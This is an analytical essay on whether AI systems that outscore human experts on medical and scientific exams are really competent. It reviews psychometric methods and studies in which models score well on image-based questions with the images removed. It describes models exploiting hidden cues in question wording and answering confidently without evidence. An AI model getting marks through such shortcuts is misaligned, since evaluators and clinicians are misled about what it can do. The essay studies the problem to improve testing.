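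In this example, skill alone can't raise a score above 80, so a score of 84 must include some help from cues. Real examiners don't know the formula, so they can't check scores against such a limit. Real candidates also use cues a little, for instance by favouring the longest option when they are stuck. If that habit varied among people independently of skill, a large study could estimate how much it adds to scores, but only over the narrow range that people cover. We could infer little from that estimate about a machine at 0.9.

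The example does not show that real systems resemble Model A. People who take the scores at face value could accept the whole example, because their argument from many different tests relies on the machines' own results, not on the human gap.

### Which questions people and models get wrong

If people and AI systems worked in broadly the same way, they should fail on the same questions. The simplest model in item response theory, the statistics behind many large exams, assumes that a question that is hard for one group is hard for every group. It gives the probability of a correct answer as σ(s − d), where s is the test taker's skill, d is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Each question has a single d for all test takers. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), a comparison of people with question-answering systems, treats a single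 scale as too limiting and models each test taker as having several skills.

An early sign that evidence from human test takers may not carry over to AI came from a school physics test on graphs of motion. *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's average score was close to that of high-school students, but that it was more consistently right on some questions and more consistently wrong on others.

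Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, measured this kind of mismatch directly. If a test's questions are ranked from easiest to hardest by how many people got them right, someone who answers three out of five correctly should mostly get the three easiest. Each pair in which they missed the easier question and solved the harder one counts as a departure from that order, so a person who solved only the three hardest would have six. The study gave three chatbots from 2024 a chemistry test and the quantitative part of a university entrance exam, 20 times each, and calculated four statistics that measure such departures. The chatbots departed from the human order more than the human test takers did in all 24 comparisons. They also differed from one another, so "chatbots" may be too broad a group to calibrate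 a test on.

That study shows that the answer patterns are odd without showing which questions are responsible. For this, test makers look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances on a question. They normally use it to catch bias, such as a mathematics question whose wording trips up second-language speakers. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, applied it to chatbots, using the same two tests and adding newer models, for six in all. For each question they fitted

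logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

where R is the number of other questions the test taker got right, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. The logit is a way of stretching probabilities so that a straight line can fit them. If β₂ isn't zero, the chatbots have a different intercept on that question, and if β₃ isn't zero, they have a different slope, much like a different loading.

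On the chemistry test, the 931 students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, going by the success rates that Zeinfeld and colleagues list for its 22 questions. The method picked out ten questions, four that favoured the chatbots and six that favoured the students. Two chemistry educators then examined them and explained eight:

| What the question involved | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
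| Conservation of matter in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
| A series of changes to a solution | 43% | 92% |
| Oxidation and reduction | 37% | 80% |
| Whether table salt consists of atoms or ions | 56% | 87% |
| Particle diagrams and symbols (first question) | 92% | 48% |
| Particle diagrams and symbols (second question) | 97% | 67% |
| Gas volume to mass, in several steps | 83% | 46% |
| Gas volumes "under the same conditions" | 78% | 37% |

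Across all 22 questions, the correlation between the students' success rates and the chatbots' was about −0.07, so a question's difficulty for students did not help predict its difficulty for chatbots. With so few questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.4. By comparison, the success rates of two random halves of the student group would have correlated almost perfectly.

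To check whether chance was producing these results, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and reran the analysis 50 times. On the entrance exam, where the method had flagged ten of 40 questions, it flagged none in any run. On the chemistry test it rarely flagged questions, except for three that it often flagged falsely. Those three separated strong students from weak ones poorly, and one of them was among the original ten.

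This check has two weaknesses. The random groups consisted of separate students, while the 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six models, and sheets from the same model are likely to resemble one another. The chatbots did have different strengths from the average student, but any six individuals might show some of that difference. The educators also knew which group each question favoured before they explained why, and people can easily find reasons for a result they have already seen.

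The chatbots also lost marks on questions with diagrams, which many models of that period read badly. A chemist without her glasses would show a similar pattern despite knowing the chemistry. Uneven performance is a reason to distrust the total score as a summary, but it isn't evidence of shortcuts. The method can also miss shortcuts. It estimates a model's ability from the rest of the test, so a cue that helped equally on every question would raise that estimate. The method would then compare the model with stronger students, no single question would stand out, and Model A could go unflagged.

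The best evidence for medicine comes from Xiong, Walker and Jiang's *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026). They had 13 freely downloadable models answer questions from the licensing exams for American doctors and physician assistants, then compared each model's right and wrong answers with how difficult the questions had been for human candidates. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 on both exams.

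Those figures are very low, but the measure can't go very high when a model gets most questions right. If a model missed only the 5% of questions that people found hardest, the correlation would still be only about 0.38, because all its correct answers count the same. The probability that a model gives to the right option varies more than a right-or-wrong score, and correlations based on it reached 0.33 on the doctors' exam and 0.39 on the other for the best models. So what is hard for people overlaps only a little with what is hard for these models. For other exams, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes models as preserving much of the human order of difficulty in some subjects and tests and far less in others. It also cites a Brazilian national exam of 1,031 questions on which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty.

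Six of the 13 models also saw pairs of questions with the correct answers and judged which question in each pair more candidates would miss. The best judge's rankings correlated at 0.42 and 0.44 with the actual difficulties. A model can evidently contain information about which questions people find hard that its own mistakes don't reflect.

One reason for the weak overlap may be that many questions are hard for people because they test memory. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, the same team, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), gave Claude Opus 5 hundreds of exam questions with their real difficulty and had it describe what made some harder than others. Length hardly mattered. Questions were easy when all the clues pointed the same way. One, for example, described a drowsy man who snores, named sleep apnoea, and asked which finding would support it (obesity). Questions were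 harder when some clues misled or several options competed. They were also harder, especially on the physician assistants' exam, when the answer depended on a fact that couldn't be worked out from the question. These are a model's hypotheses, and giving them to other models didn't reliably improve those models' predictions of difficulty. But if the hypothesis about memory is right, such questions distinguish well-read people from others and would be much less useful for distinguishing between AI systems trained on most of the medical literature.

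No study here makes the comparison most relevant to this debate, which is a question-by-question comparison of an AI system's errors with those of the experts it outscored. The human groups were students and exam candidates, not specialists, and most of the models were well below the best of 2026.

### What an exam has to assume

The most thorough failures of invariance come from personality questionnaires. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, compared three models with about a million people and found that the models tended to agree with both of two opposite statements, such as "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". The excess agreement was 0.6 to 1.5 points on a five-point scale, compared with roughly zero for people, although GPT-4's figure was within the human range. On a second questionnaire, none of the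 models reproduced the five separate traits that appear in human answers. The 2026 paper adds that openness explains about 36% of the variation in people's answers to a question about being inventive, but about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers across 100 runs. GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run to 18 of the 60 questions. These findings bear less on tests of skill because, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*, personality tests measure typical behaviour while cognitive tests measure speed or accuracy. A skill test also has an answer key, so a program that always chose option A would fail a well-designed one, whereas a program that agreed with every statement on a personality questionnaire would get an unremarkable profile.

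Defenders of exam scores can build on that contrast, because a correct diagnosis is correct under any theory, while an extraversion score has no meaning apart from the theory of extraversion. Lin's scheme partly supports them, because it ties the evidence a researcher needs to the claim being made. A researcher who claims only that a model performs a task reliably just has to show accuracy on that task, but one who compares people and models on a psychological property has to establish invariance first.

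Brodeur and colleagues could therefore report, without assuming a shared scale, that o1 found the right diagnosis for the Boston emergency patients at triage more often than either physician. Claiming that o1 has more diagnostic skill than the physicians requires that assumption. Most headlines make the claim about skill, although most of the data support the comparison of how often each was right.

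Falling back on plain counts of correct answers is a problem because the counts depend on which questions are in the test. The chatbots were ahead on 14 of the 22 chemistry questions and behind on the other eight. They would have won an exam made up of the 14 by 90% to 66%, and lost one made up of the eight by 52% to 81%. I sorted the questions by result, so no real exam would be so lopsided, but a syllabus with more diagrams would have shifted the totals against the chatbots.

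Sühr and colleagues make the same complaint about MMLU, a popular set of exam questions for language models. It has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average gives law more weight, though nobody has argued that law is the better sign of general intelligence.

The mix of questions matters less with human candidates, because people who do well on one part of a professional exam tend to do well on the rest. A machine's lead over people may not survive a change of questions, so researchers need to check it each time. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models and that rankings often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test from scratch. But they add that this stability depends on the models having learned from the same data, which a person and a language model never have.

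### Too few models to calibrate on

Invariance is also hard to test in practice, as its advocates acknowledge. Estimating intercepts and loadings requires a sample of test takers who vary in skill. Physicians are easy to sample in principle, but nobody has settled whether a language model counts as a single test taker or as a population from which each run is drawn. If each model is one test taker, there are few independent ones, because many of the about 4,500 models listed on a public leaderboard were adaptations of a handful of originals. If each run is a test taker, the sample can be as large as anyone likes, but its members are nearly identical, as the 18 unchanging answers from GPT-4 illustrate.

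Researchers have tried treating models as a population anyway. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. This gives some support to taking scores at face value, since a model that does well on one test usually does well on others, but it doesn't establish that the factor is a human ability. Sühr and colleagues suggest that such a factor might reflect little more than a model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Ilić and Gignac, whose earlier analysis is reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), expected to find the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but settled on a different structure with two factors.

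The difficulty is worst for the systems that prompted the debate. If a model answers every question correctly, its answers don't vary, so researchers can't estimate its intercepts and loadings or test for invariance. The lack of a test result isn't evidence that the model and humans share a scale, and the gap between human experts and novices can't replace that evidence. Defenders of the scores can still fairly object that a perfect candidate could never meet this standard.

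An examiner can give a model the same test again with one detail changed, as often as necessary, without earlier attempts affecting its answers. This is an advantage over testing doctors, who would remember the questions. In the invented example, removing the cue from the test would cut Model A's score from 84 to 48 and Model B's only from 84 to 80.

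## The case that a different process can still be competence

Suppose an examiner removes every cue anyone can think of and the model still scores 84. Model A would have dropped to the level of a novice, so this model must be doing something better. Its process could still be nothing like a doctor's. Norman's clinicians and students all began with several possible diagnoses and tried to rule them in or out, whereas the model might compare the case with hundreds of diseases at once. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that such a difference is no reason to deny that a model has a skill.

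Millière and Rathkopf start from the distinction between performance and competence, which they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. Psychologists who study people allow for both possibilities, but according to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about good performance without competence.

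### Failures that don't show a lack of competence

Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack it "auxiliary oversight". The failure may come from something else the test happened to require. In one of their examples, Hu and Frank examined whether models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better English often gave worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. Many fluent speakers would also struggle with questions about grammar.

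Testing people and models under unequal conditions can produce the same mistake. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. Microsoft's first expert baseline had the opposite problem, because the doctors worked without their usual help.

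A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Some models fail a hard problem when they have to answer at once but solve it if they first write out intermediate steps. A model can also contain a sound method but perform poorly because another process interferes with it. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network formed a general method, but memorised answers kept interfering with its performance on new sums until a later phase of training removed them.

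The chatbots that lost marks on particle diagrams may have an excuse of this kind on a chemistry test, but they would not have one on a radiology exam, where reading images is the skill being tested. The phrase "under ideal conditions" could be used to excuse any failure, so anyone who defends a model this way ought to name the obstacle and show that removing it, for instance by describing the diagrams in words, restores the score.

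### Adding with a table and adding with angles

The opposite error is to assume that if a model matches or beats people by a different method, its method must lack generality. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism" and illustrate it with addition. A model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums isn't competent at addition, because it can't do sums that aren't in the table. But a network that has learned a general method is competent, even if people add differently.

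A tester could tell these apart by using longer numbers. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a computer could easily store all their sums. There are 81 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a table of a trillion sums would cover about one pair in 80 million. A system that correctly adds even a few randomly chosen ten-digit pairs is almost certainly not using such a table.

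It needn't be adding in columns and carrying digits either. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a 2025 workshop paper the title *Language models use trigonometry to do addition*. A simple, invented version of the idea is a dial with 100 marks. Turn the pointer by 27 marks, then by another 45, and it stops at 72. A network could calculate where the pointer ends up from the sines and cosines of the two angles:

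cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

Schools don't teach children to add this way, but unlike the table, the method works for pairs of numbers that the network has never seen. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general and flexible a system's computations are, not by how closely they resemble a person's.

They leave resemblance out because if a definition of reasoning included facts about brains, no silicon computer could ever reason, whatever it did, and an experiment would be pointless. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, but they object to treating that starting point as a requirement. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe a similar development in physics. People first understood temperature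 through objects that felt hot. Mercury thermometers agreed roughly with touch, gave more regular results, and eventually fitted into a theory of moving molecules, after which nobody used touch to check the thermometer. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) goes further and questions whether researchers should evaluate language models on tests meant for people at all.

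In medicine, part of a doctor's competence is a memorised lookup table. Doctors don't work out the antidote to a poison from first principles, and memorising it gives a model the same knowledge a toxicologist has. Diagnosis requires more than memory because findings combine in too many ways. Just 30 yes-or-no findings allow more than a billion combinations, so a doctor or model that reliably diagnoses new patients must have some way of going beyond remembered cases.

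Evidence of competence in a model that outscores specialists would include correct diagnoses on unpublished records from several hospitals, answers that change when a decisive finding changes, and answers that stay the same when only the wording changes. The opposite of any of these results would count against it, and sensitivity to wording is a real possibility. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores. Cronbach and Meehl repeat Gulliksen's point that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their performance in school, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Similarly, if practice on exam questions raised a model's exam score but did not improve its diagnoses of new patients, the score would be poor evidence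 of diagnostic skill. None of these checks requires the model to consider diseases in the order a doctor would.

### What the skill has to be for a test to measure it

Critics and defenders of a machine's score may also disagree because they mean different things by validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares causal, inferential and nomological accounts of validity. The Boston experiment, in which o1 outscored both physicians at triage, is a convenient example to apply them to.

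On the causal account in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Validity here is a property of the test, whereas the American *Standards* attach it to interpretations of scores. The Boston cases would measure o1's diagnostic skill only if o1 has such a skill and differences in that skill produce differences in the score. The definition doesn't require the skill to work as it does in people, so a strange but general method could qualify.

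A high score can't establish that by itself. A researcher would want to find the mechanism in the network that does the diagnosing, disable it, and see whether the score falls. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, makes such experiments possible in principle. Freiesleben objects that it has mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, which are far from a mechanism for reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf consider such research essential but warn that researchers can decode a feature from a network even when the feature contributes little to what the network does. Finding a representation of "pneumonia" inside o1 would therefore not show that o1 used it to reach the diagnosis.

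The inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined, starts from the conclusion someone wants to draw. In Kane's version, as Cook and Hatala explain it, an assessor reasons from a performance to a score, then to performance in the test setting generally, then to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. Any of these steps can fail. *Using Kane’s validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* gives the steps their usual names: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implications. *The interpretation-use argument* stresses that assessors should first state their claim, and that Kane meant the four steps as examples to adapt to that claim.

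In Boston, blinded grading supports the scoring step fairly well. Generalization is harder to support. The lead at triage was statistically significant, which is a reason to expect it in more patients from the same department, but much less reason to expect it in London. Extrapolation to a doctor's actual work needs its own evidence, and so does a decision to let o1 give second opinions. A failure at a later step would not invalidate the earlier ones, so even if o1 turned out to be useless on the ward, it would still have produced better lists for the Boston patients.

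The inferential account places the fewest restrictions on how a machine works. But examiners can't apply their background knowledge of doctors to o1, so they have to replace it with observations of o1 or systems like it.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form a nomological network. They illustrate this with an invented test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by a student's fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly the student thinks during painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, so it is fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition. The gap between experts and novices would be one relation in such a network, and Cronbach and Meehl expected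 even that relation to be imperfect. Members of different groups should overlap, so scores that match group membership too closely are suspicious.

On the nomological account, an above-expert diagnostic score would need to go together with the other things a theory of diagnosis predicts, such as choosing useful tests, judging probabilities well and noticing what could kill the patient. The evidence on o1-preview is mixed, since its large lead on decisions about what to do next did not extend to listing the dangerous conditions. This unevenness bears on what the diagnostic score means, though it is a separate matter for someone who cares only about the share of correct diagnoses.

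### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because he finds the others incomplete. His objection to the causal account is that he is unsure what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in the ways people associate with reasoning. A supporter of that account could reply that nobody should then speak of measuring a model's reasoning. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, since such words help people describe and predict what models do. If the supporter instead identified the capability with the behaviour, there would be no cause left, because doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause doing well on another. He also objects that the inferential account focuses on conclusions drawn from a score and does little to clarify what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical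 constructs typically need a network.

He thinks the network has to come before the benchmark. To measure reasoning, he would start with Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would design a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check across many models whether that score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

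When results don't fit the theory, either the tests or the theory could be at fault. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that language models are very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers are still learning to design them well. But the theory describes people, and he acknowledges that reasoning may relate differently to a machine's other abilities than it does to a person's.

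Freiesleben differs here from Millière and Rathkopf. Requiring a machine to have a human profile of strengths and weaknesses comes close to mechanistic chauvinism, applied to a whole set of abilities instead of one method. Freiesleben defends starting with human theory because people who hear "reasoning" will expect whatever usually comes with it in a person. That is a good reason to test those expectations and to warn people when a machine doesn't meet them, but a weaker reason to deny that a machine with a poor working memory can reason.

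Borsboom's deeper objection is that correlations, however large, don't show what produced a score. He points out that the loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning rise and fall together because both depend on the same electrical discharge, yet a sound meter doesn't measure light. With AI systems, the common cause might be model size. If two benchmark scores each correlate 0.9 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.81 with each other (0.9 × 0.9). A theory that predicted a strong link between the two abilities would then appear to have passed its test.

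*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the common factors researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. The thesis proposes a statistical model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect scores with some measurement error. When fitted to a large set of public results, this statistical model removed a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set better than a method based on scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from size). This is progress, but correlations across a collection of models don't show what a particular model does when it answers a question, and most arguments about above-expert scores concern a single model.

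Freiesleben answers that a real cause behind the scores should leave systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition for one. If there is no such cause, agreement still partly justifies describing machines in the vocabulary of human psychology. He also thinks networks can be much richer for machines than for people, because one model can take hundreds of tests, far more than one volunteer can. But agreement is necessary only if the network makes the right predictions for machines, which is the point in dispute. In addition to using correlations, Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching how people carry out a test, as one of the best informal ways to learn what accounts for their scores.

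### General up to a point

The dial with 100 marks adds any two numbers correctly as long as the total is below 100. For 70 + 45, the pointer passes the top and stops at 15. The dial would get a perfect score on an exam made up only of smaller sums, regardless of their number or wording. So a method can answer endless new questions of one kind, without a table or a cue, and still fail when the kind of question changes.

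Even within one kind of question, a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. If a system answers 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the examiner can be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 3% of such questions. In an emergency department with 50,000 patients a year, 3% is 1,500 people. Testing the system on more questions could lower the 3% limit, but it wouldn't show how the system performs on patients who differ from those in the sample.

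Millière and Rathkopf don't say how general a method has to be, and their addition example makes the question look easier than it is, since everyone agrees on what counts as a sum but not on what counts as a diagnosis. In most of the medical comparisons, the system received text that a clinician had prepared or a patient had typed. A model could have a general method for written cases and still do badly with a frightened patient who contradicts himself.

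People's skills have limits too. A bookkeeper who adds perfectly on paper may be lost when asked to add two ten-digit numbers in her head, but nobody concludes that she can't add. The doctors in the typed consultations were likewise using a format they weren't used to. It would be unfair to demand unlimited generality from a machine; its method only needs to be as general as the claim made for it. If the claim is that a model diagnoses written cases better than most specialists, its method must work across written cases, including ones from hospitals and patients unlike those in the test. The claim that it is better at diagnosis in general is much broader, and more written cases can't support it.

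## Whether the model used the evidence it was given

When a radiologist answers a question about a chest X-ray, the examiner can assume the radiologist looked at it. A model's answer might come from the X-ray, from the wording of the question and its options, or from a copy of the question in the training text, and it would get the same mark in each case. Comparing experts with novices won't distinguish these sources, because all of them look at the X-ray. In the earlier example of skill and cues, they would all have a cue use of zero.

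The basic check is to remove the information a question is supposed to test and see how much the score drops. Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions about X-rays. If it scores about 25% without the images, as expected from guessing, its original score depended on them. If it still scores 75%, it can get nearly the same score without seeing the images, so the original score is poor evidence that it can read an X-ray.

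### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four American health systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without seeing the images, and radiologists checked samples of its work. Three radiology residents then answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases and scored 65.66%, 69.70% and 77.27%, an average of about 71%. MedGemma, a Google model for medical text and images, scored 83.84%, answering correctly on about 13 more cases than the best resident. Pal and colleagues called this the first time AI had consistently surpassed experts at interpreting chest X-rays, but "experts" overstates the qualifications of residents, who are still in training.

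Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tried the same benchmark with a text-only language model. It had 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 of the public practice questions with the X-rays removed, then tested it on questions it had never seen. It outscored every leading multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text) they compared it with, including some over a hundred times its size. It also outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. If the radiologists were Pal's three residents, its score was around 80%.

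Asadi and colleagues attribute this to hidden cues in the wording and structure of the questions, but they don't identify the cues. One possibility is that the wrong options, which GPT-4o made up, differ in tone or detail from findings taken from a real report. Another is that some answers can be guessed from how radiologists usually write. More than a third of the questions concern what an X-ray does not show, and radiologists routinely write "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung), so a collapsed lung would be a good guess whenever a question asks which finding is absent.

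If a model can outscore the residents without seeing the X-rays, then MedGemma's 83.84% is not evidence that it reads X-rays better than they do. This doesn't show that MedGemma got its marks from the text. The small model had trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style, which no resident had done and a general model may not have done either. Its success shows that the cues exist and that a model can learn them.

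### General models with the images removed

Models without that special practice also do well when the images are missing. Asadi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 six tests about images or videos, first as intended and then without the images, and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the tests and was highest on the medical ones.

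These shares are somewhat misleading because they include marks that anyone would get by luck. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and tossed a coin without them would "keep" 71% of its accuracy. It is fairer to subtract chance from both scores first:

share kept above chance = (score without images − chance) ÷ (score with images − chance)

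MicroVQA is a test of 1,042 questions about microscope images. Most questions have five options, and random answers score 22%. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy by the simple ratio and 55% by the ratio corrected for chance. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 68.8% to 32.1% without the images, keeping 47% by the simple ratio and 22% by the corrected one.

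Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model on every test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro appears to be an exception. In the counts they report for their method of cleaning the tests, the images more than doubled its score on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, a test of specialist medical knowledge. Unless those counts come from a different run, the most accurate of the three models in that exercise also depended most on the images.

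Scores without the images matter for comparisons with experts too. In *MicroVQA* (2025), which introduced the microscope test, the biologists who wrote the questions answered one another's, with the images, internet access and three minutes for each question. They scored 50.3%, though they worked in different subfields and were often answering outside their own. OpenAI's o1 scored slightly higher, at 52.8%, and got 49.2% without the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 44.0% when given only the answer options.

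The MicroVQA paper argues that a question can require vision even if a model can guess the answer without the image. If the question is what colour the grass is in a photograph of a field, "green" is a good guess, but the grass might be brown, and you have to look to know. That is correct, but a model that gets the mark by guessing "green" hasn't shown that it can see.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 five-option questions from a New England Journal of Medicine collection. Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer these questions from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images. Without them it scored 37.7%, well above the 20% expected from guessing, so clinicians' judgement is an unreliable way to keep cues out of a test. But the images added nearly 29 points, and it is hard to see how GPT-5 could have gained those without using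 them.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Researchers who test a model without the image usually tell it that the image is missing. MicroVQA's no-image test, for example, included an instruction to ignore any mention of an image and try to answer anyway. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both with the image simply left out and with an added sentence saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the added sentence on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it was lower in 23 subjects and higher in five.

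This weakens the usual check. If a warning makes a model worse at answering without the image, a researcher who gives the warning will underestimate how many marks the model can get from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different ways, and that it exploits hidden patterns only when it proceeds as if an image were there. They may be right, but they tested only one model with one form of warning, and the warning might simply have made the model more cautious. Under either explanation, researchers should also run the check without the warning.

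The check can also fail because a model refuses to answer. On Gu's 175 questions, GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images, far below chance, because it kept declining. A doctor would want it to refuse, but its score then doesn't show how much it relies on the text when an image is present.

Refusals are still the exception. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 models gave confident answers 57–75% of the time when they had no relevant visual evidence. Training can lower this rate. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports cutting it from 45–88% to 3–18% when the image was blank or the wrong one, though the training also led to some refusals when the image was fine. A model trained this way would keep almost none of its score on the basic check. That would not prove that it reads images, because the training might have changed only what it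 does when the relevant image is missing.

### Throwing out the questions a model can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing tests. Every model being compared takes the test without images. The researchers then discard each question that at least one model got right and test the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. About a quarter of the questions remained in each of three tests. The no-image percentages below are calculated from the published counts of correct answers.

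| Test, with questions before and after | Model | All questions, no images | All questions, images | Remaining questions, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (1,042 → 240) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 → 514) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
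| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (1,730 → 428) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

The filter by itself lowers scores a lot. GPT-5.1's fall from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model failed to use the images, even though blind guessing among five options would score 20%.

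Suppose a model correctly reads the image on 30% of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It scores 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 44%. Without images, it guesses on every question and gets 20% right, and the researchers discard those questions. If the model makes the same guess when it can't read an image as it does when there is no image, this removes all its lucky guesses, and it scores 30% on the remaining questions. Its score falls 14 points even though the test contained no cues and its ability to read images hasn't changed.

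After cleaning, 20% is therefore the wrong baseline. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, because only questions it had got wrong remain. If its answers varied at random between runs, it would score about 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, which is between the two, so we can't tell from its score whether it used the images a little or not at all.

The filter removes more questions when it uses three models. At least one of three independent guessers would be right on 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would remove about half of a test even if every question required its image. According to the published counts, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly with images. Only 37 of those are among the 240 questions that remain, so the filter removed the other 604. GPT-5.1 answered only 456 questions correctly without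 images, so it got at least 148 of the removed questions right with the image and wrong without it. The cleaned test should contain such questions, but the filter removed them because a Gemini model had answered them correctly without the image. Some of the 148 will reflect ordinary variation between runs, but the method discarded at least four-fifths of the questions on which the image seems to have made the difference.

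The filter was about as severe on MMMU-Pro, and the models still scored 67–73% on questions that none of them could answer without the image. This is strong evidence that these models use images, at least the diagrams and pictures in academic exams. Microscope images may be harder for them. When three biomedical experts reviewed 30 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes on MicroVQA, they attributed half to misreading the image.

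Asadi and colleagues say that cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. The biologists' 50.3% covers the full test, so it can't serve as an expert baseline for the 240 questions. Asadi and colleagues also say they are not claiming that models never use images, and that their findings don't apply to reasoning from text.

### Changing the evidence instead of removing it

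A model's reaction to a blank image may have little to do with how it treats a real X-ray, because a blank image is an odd input. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) showed this by replacing the X-ray with a photograph of a cat and asking several models whether the patient had some condition. Whenever the models that normally used X-rays answered, they said "no", so their remaining score was the share of questions for which "no" was correct.

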